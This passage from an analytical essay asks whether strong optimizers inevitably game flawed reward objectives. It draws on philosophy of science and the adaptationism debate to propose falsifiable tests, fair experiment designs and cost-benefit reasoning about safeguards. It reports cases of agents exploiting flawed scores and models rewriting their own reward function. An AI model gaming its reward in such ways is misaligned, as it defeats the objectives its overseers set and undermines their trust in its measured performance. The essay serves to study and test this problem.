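For most complex tasks, nobody can calculate what a perfect optimizer would do, so a run without gaming shows only that any threshold for gaming must lie above the strength tested. The claim can be refuted if its defender sets an upper limit on that threshold. Suppose a defender says that, for any reward model trained on fewer than 10,000 comparisons, true quality will be falling by the time a language model picks the best of 60,000 answers. If a team tests such a reward model and quality is still rising at 60,000, the defender is wrong. If quality is falling, the result supports the claim, because the test could have gone the other way.

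Kovarik and colleagues make the same distinction for extinction when they contrast their weak version with a "quantitative version" that would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm and how that amount depends on the goal. They don't attempt the estimate. Nobody could responsibly test one for extinction, but an ordinary experiment could test one for gaming.

No observation would clearly count against the trend version until someone chooses a measure of strength. If strength means the optimization pressure on a given agent, the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues describe gives a reason to expect more gaming on average as strength increases, because the true reward could start to fall each time the optimizer reaches a new limit. But in most of their data points, the true reward never fell. For many individual objectives, then, more strength does not bring more gaming, though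 it may on average.

If strength means general ability, the results from 2026 conflict, because more capable models gamed their objectives less in two studies and more in one. A defender of the claim can say that ability is the wrong measure of strength, but would then have to discard the supporting study as well as the two opposing ones.

The frequency version fails if it claims gaming in 95 percent of cases and the cases are those researchers have counted so far. Pan and colleagues found gaming with five of nine proxies, and Karwowski and colleagues found a fall in 19.3 percent of data points. A defender could correctly reply that these cases weren't typical. Karwowski and colleagues report that falls were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe in agents that gave little weight to future rewards, so a different mix of cases would have produced a different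 share. But that reply would be equally correct if the share had been 95 percent.

### When a rescue is legitimate

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists, like defenders of the claim, have to explain away awkward results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, he held that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

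A test of the claim about optimizers relies on at least four such assumptions: the optimizer was strong, the score was imperfect, the agent could reach an exploit with its available actions, and the observers would have noticed if it had used one. If a CoastRunners boat finishes the race without turning aside for points, the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false. The three rescues in the Breakout case all defend the claim by rejecting an assumption, which will sometimes be correct.

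Astronomers twice tried to save Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an undiscovered planet, and succeeded once. When Uranus didn't move as the theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

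The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging such rescues by the predictions they lead to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he accepted that scientists protect a *hard core* of central ideas by changing the assumptions around it. He called a series of changes *progressive* if each new version of the theory predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. A series that only protects the core is *degenerating*. By this standard, the proposal of an eighth planet was a good rescue because it predicted where the planet would be, and astronomers found it there.

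"The optimizer was too weak" resembles another of Lakatos's examples. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Nobody saw this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. His supporters could say it was too small for their instruments, and astronomers with better telescopes confirmed this in 1838. Lakatos thought scientists may keep their central ideas for a while without a testable explanation of what has gone wrong, so a defender of the claim about optimizers doesn't have to produce one immediately either.

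But the excuse about telescopes came with a fairly clear idea of what a better telescope would show. A defender who calls an optimizer too weak can be equally clear. If an agent trains on a flawed score in the flying game Riverraid and doesn't game it, the defender could predict that a network ten times larger will game the same score. If the larger network does, the defender's excuse has led to a discovery. If it doesn't, and the defender asks for another factor of ten, the defender has protected the claim without making it more informative.

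The Riverraid experiments by Pan and colleagues may contain an example of each kind. A defender could have blamed weak optimization for the harmless result with the smooth-movement score and predicted that longer training would do harm. That prediction would apparently have been right. With the penalty for shooting, however, larger networks played better, so a defender who still blames weak optimization has to explain why the first increases in strength helped.

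The same rescue appears in policy research. Uuk and colleagues note that the systems in their review are about a generation out of date and that weak evidence at one level of capability doesn't limit what may happen at a higher one. They add that the review doesn't disconfirm the theoretical arguments for a loss of control, partly because the behaviour may emerge only above the levels tested so far. This reasoning is sound. It would become a progressive change, in Lakatos's sense, if a defender used it to make a forecast, such as how often newer models will rewrite their own reward function in the test that Denison and his co-authors used.

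### Five gamed objectives out of nine

Rescues greatly affect how much a set of results can show. One way to measure that effect is to compare how probable the results are under two rival views. The biologists David Baum and Michael Donoghue propose a comparison of this kind in *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a collection of essays on evolution. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they would divide the probability of a trait evolving through natural selection for a particular role by the probability of it evolving without such selection.

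For gaming, suppose that one view expects it in 95 percent of tests and a rival view expects it in 50 percent. The calculation below uses the result from Pan and colleagues, five cases of gaming in nine tests, and treats the tests as independent for illustration. Each case of gaming is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as probable on the 95 percent view. Each case without gaming is 0.5/0.05, or 10, times as probable on the 50 percent view. The whole result therefore favours the 50 percent view by

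10⁴ / 1.9⁵ ≈ 404 to 1.

The four cases without gaming affect the result much more than the five with it, because each one counts heavily against a view that expects gaming nearly everywhere. Excluding some of those four changes the result greatly.

| Cases without gaming set aside | What remains | View that the result seems to favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 9 | 50 percent, by about 400 to 1 |
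| One | 5 of 8 | 50 percent, by about 40 to 1 |
| Two | 5 of 7 | 50 percent, by about 4 to 1 |
| Three | 5 of 6 | 95 percent, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| Four | 5 of 5 | 95 percent, by about 25 to 1 |

These figures are valid only if cases are set aside for reasons unrelated to their results. For example, if the researchers had agreed beforehand to exclude any game whose code contained no exploit, and two games turned out to have none, 4 to 1 would be the right figure.

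The figure of 25 to 1 does not hold if the defender can set aside any case after seeing that it contains no gaming. The remaining cases will then all contain gaming, whichever view is true. The 95 percent view also no longer gives a case without gaming a 5 percent chance, because the defender can say that any such case was not a test. That view would then be equally consistent with gaming in one, five or all nine of the nine cases, so the result favours neither view.

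Even without any rescues, the comparison is weaker evidence than 400 to 1 suggests. Four of the nine proxies were for simulated traffic, and if objectives in similar settings tend to succeed or fail together, the nine tests provide less evidence than nine independent ones would. The result still counts heavily against a gaming rate of 95 percent, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is 50 percent. A rate of 60 percent fits slightly better than 50, and a rate of 30 percent fits only about three times worse.

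### Testing a claim about most cases

Evolutionary biologists have had a similar argument about *adaptationism*, the view that natural selection is the only important cause of most traits. Critics called it untestable because, when a real trait differs from the best possible version predicted by a model, a biologist can always say that the model left out something about the animal and build another one. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), Orzack and Sober answered that the same complaint would make the rival view untestable too, since explanations without natural selection are just as easy to invent.

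One proposal is to treat adaptationism as a claim about most traits above the level of molecules. A single counterexample would refute a claim about all such traits, but few biologists believe that stronger claim. Checking a claim about most traits requires a count, so biologists would test a separate model for each of many traits and record how many models succeed. One would test the frequency version of the claim about optimizers the same way.

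The count is reliable only if the individual tests are. For each trait, Orzack and Sober distinguish three hypotheses: natural selection played some role in its evolution, selection was an important cause, or selection is enough to explain the trait and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. In one example, a female digger wasp can dig her own nest or enter another wasp's. A model of the best mix of the two matched the behaviour of wasps in New Hampshire, and individual wasps didn't differ significantly from one another, which supports the most demanding hypothesis. The researchers couldn't reconcile the model with their Michigan data. In a study of the ratio of sons to daughters in another wasp, the models mostly predicted the right direction but the wrong numbers. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important there, but that the behaviour wasn't shown to be the best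 possible.

A flaw in the score probably influences almost every agent trained on it to some degree. The claim that an agent owes most of its score to the flaw, as the burning boat did, is much stronger. An experiment that checks only whether the score rose faster than the true value can't distinguish between these claims, so researchers have to decide beforehand how much of the score must come from the flaw to count as gaming.

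Orzack and Sober show that without an agreed standard for a good fit, biologists can judge the same data differently. One pair of biologists wrote that predictions about wasps came true "with incredible precision", while another biologist saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data. Orzack and Sober also allow biologists to revise a model that fails, but only if they have an independent reason for the revision. Similarly, if an optimizer doesn't game its objective, calling it "too weak" requires some evidence of weakness other than the absence of gaming.

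They suggest that 40 or 50 properly designed studies might be enough, and that 45 successes out of 50 would justify accepting adaptationism. Suppose the same rule were applied to gaming. If optimizers gamed 95 percent of objectives, a random sample of 50 would contain at least 45 gamed ones about 96 percent of the time. If they gamed 75 percent, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. A defender of the 95 percent claim could therefore agree to give it up after any result below 45, with only about a 4 percent risk of abandoning it if it is true.

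Related cases are hard to count. Orzack and Sober counted three related traits in one wasp as a single case, but they admit that they don't know what to do if one of two related traits passes and the other fails. The same problem arises in Pan and colleagues' simulated epidemic, where one of the two proxies led to gaming and the other didn't.

Orzack and Sober hoped their proposed test would produce a result within about ten years, but *Optimality Explanations* reports that few biologists, if any, use optimality models to test adaptationism in this way. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a reprint of a 1996 reply, call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, one of their objections is that whether a trait is the best available is a separate question from how important selection was.

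AI researchers can create new cases and repeat them, whereas biologists have to work with the species that exist. But AI researchers have no agreed list of imperfect objectives to sample at random, just as biologists have no agreed list of traits. Anyone who states what share of imperfect objectives are gamed therefore has to define the set first, for instance as every score that a particular company used to train its agents last year.

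### A fair test

A fair test could start with such a set. Someone who won't run the optimizers would draw the objectives at random, write down the true objective for each, and choose one definition of gaming. The researchers would then measure strength by training a copy of each agent on an accurate score. If the copy gets within, say, 10 percent of the best known result, the agent counts as strong, whatever it later does with the flawed score.

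They would also have to show that each flawed score contains an exploit within the agent's reach. One way is to write a script that uses only actions available to the agent and exploits the flaw to outscore the best known honest play. Another is to reward a separate copy of the agent directly for using the exploit and see whether it learns to. If the copy learns the exploit but the agent in the main experiment never discovers it, a defender of the claim can still say that the search was too weak. However, that reply moves back towards a definition of "strong" that makes the claim true automatically.

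An experiment that meets this requirement by including only objectives with known exploits will probably overstate how often optimizers game objectives in general. It can test the universal version, or a frequency claim about exploitable objectives, but an estimate for all objectives must also include those without known exploits.

The researchers also need a stopping rule, such as giving each agent ten times as much training as its copy needed on the accurate score. Without a rule, a team that hopes to find no gaming can stop early, and a team that hopes to find gaming can continue until something looks like it. If each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, a team that checks 100 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one.

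The experiment should include cases in which the rival views make different predictions. The cleaning robot is a simple example, with gaming defined as a fall in the true value from its peak.

| Case | Universal version | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed score, one hour to divide between two rooms | Gaming | Gaming |
| Same flawed score, an hour for each room | Gaming | No gaming |
| Accurate score, one hour to divide between two rooms | No prediction | No gaming |

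If gaming occurs only in the first case, the universal version is wrong. If it occurs in both of the first two cases, the conditional version is wrong, at least in the form that relies on the geometry of what the agent can do. If it occurs in neither, both versions are wrong. Any gaming that the researchers record in the last case, where the score is accurate, must be a false alarm, so that case shows how far to trust the results from the others.

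For a robot this simple, anyone can work out the answer on paper. The experiment becomes informative in games small enough for researchers to calculate which behaviours score best, but large enough that a real learning algorithm may not find them. A perfect optimizer would use the best exploit by definition, so the open question is how often strong but imperfect optimizers do.

### Assuming gaming as a precaution

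Some defenders may reply that engineers can assume a strong optimizer will game every score, and build in safeguards, even if nobody ever tests the assumption. Biologists have a similar idea. The *Adaptationism* entry distinguishes the belief that natural selection explains most traits from *methodological* adaptationism, the policy of looking for adaptation first. That policy could be the most efficient way to study a trait even if adaptations were rare.

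The argument for caution is strong if safeguards take few resources. Suppose checking an agent's behaviour uses 1 unit of resources, and undetected gaming causes a loss of 100 units. If the check always catches gaming in time, it is worth making whenever the chance of gaming is above 1 percent. It is therefore worth making whether the true share is 19, 55 or 95 percent, so its being worthwhile isn't evidence for any of these figures.

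The share of cases that involve gaming matters more if safeguards give up a lot of value. The early stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested often gave up a good deal of reward. Suppose a safeguard loses 20 units of value and gaming would lose 60. The safeguard is worth using only if the chance of gaming is above one in three, so a designer should use it if they expect gaming in 55 percent of cases but not if they expect it in 19 percent. The designer can't settle this choice by assuming the worst unless the harm from gaming is so large that even a small chance of it would justify the loss.

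Uuk and colleagues apply the precautionary principle in a more limited way. They argue that weak evidence of possibly catastrophic behaviour "warrants structured evidence-seeking, not dismissal". They also advise regulators with limited resources not to neglect risks backed by stronger evidence. On this approach, the untested claim is a reason to run tests, whereas a designer who assumes that gaming will happen may see no need for them.

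Precautions can also prevent a company from gathering this evidence. A company that fixes every flaw it finds before training starts never learns which of those flaws its agents would have exploited. It could instead let the agents train behind safeguards and record each attempt the safeguards block. This would still protect the company, and it could count how many of its flawed scores the agents tried to game and how many they left alone.
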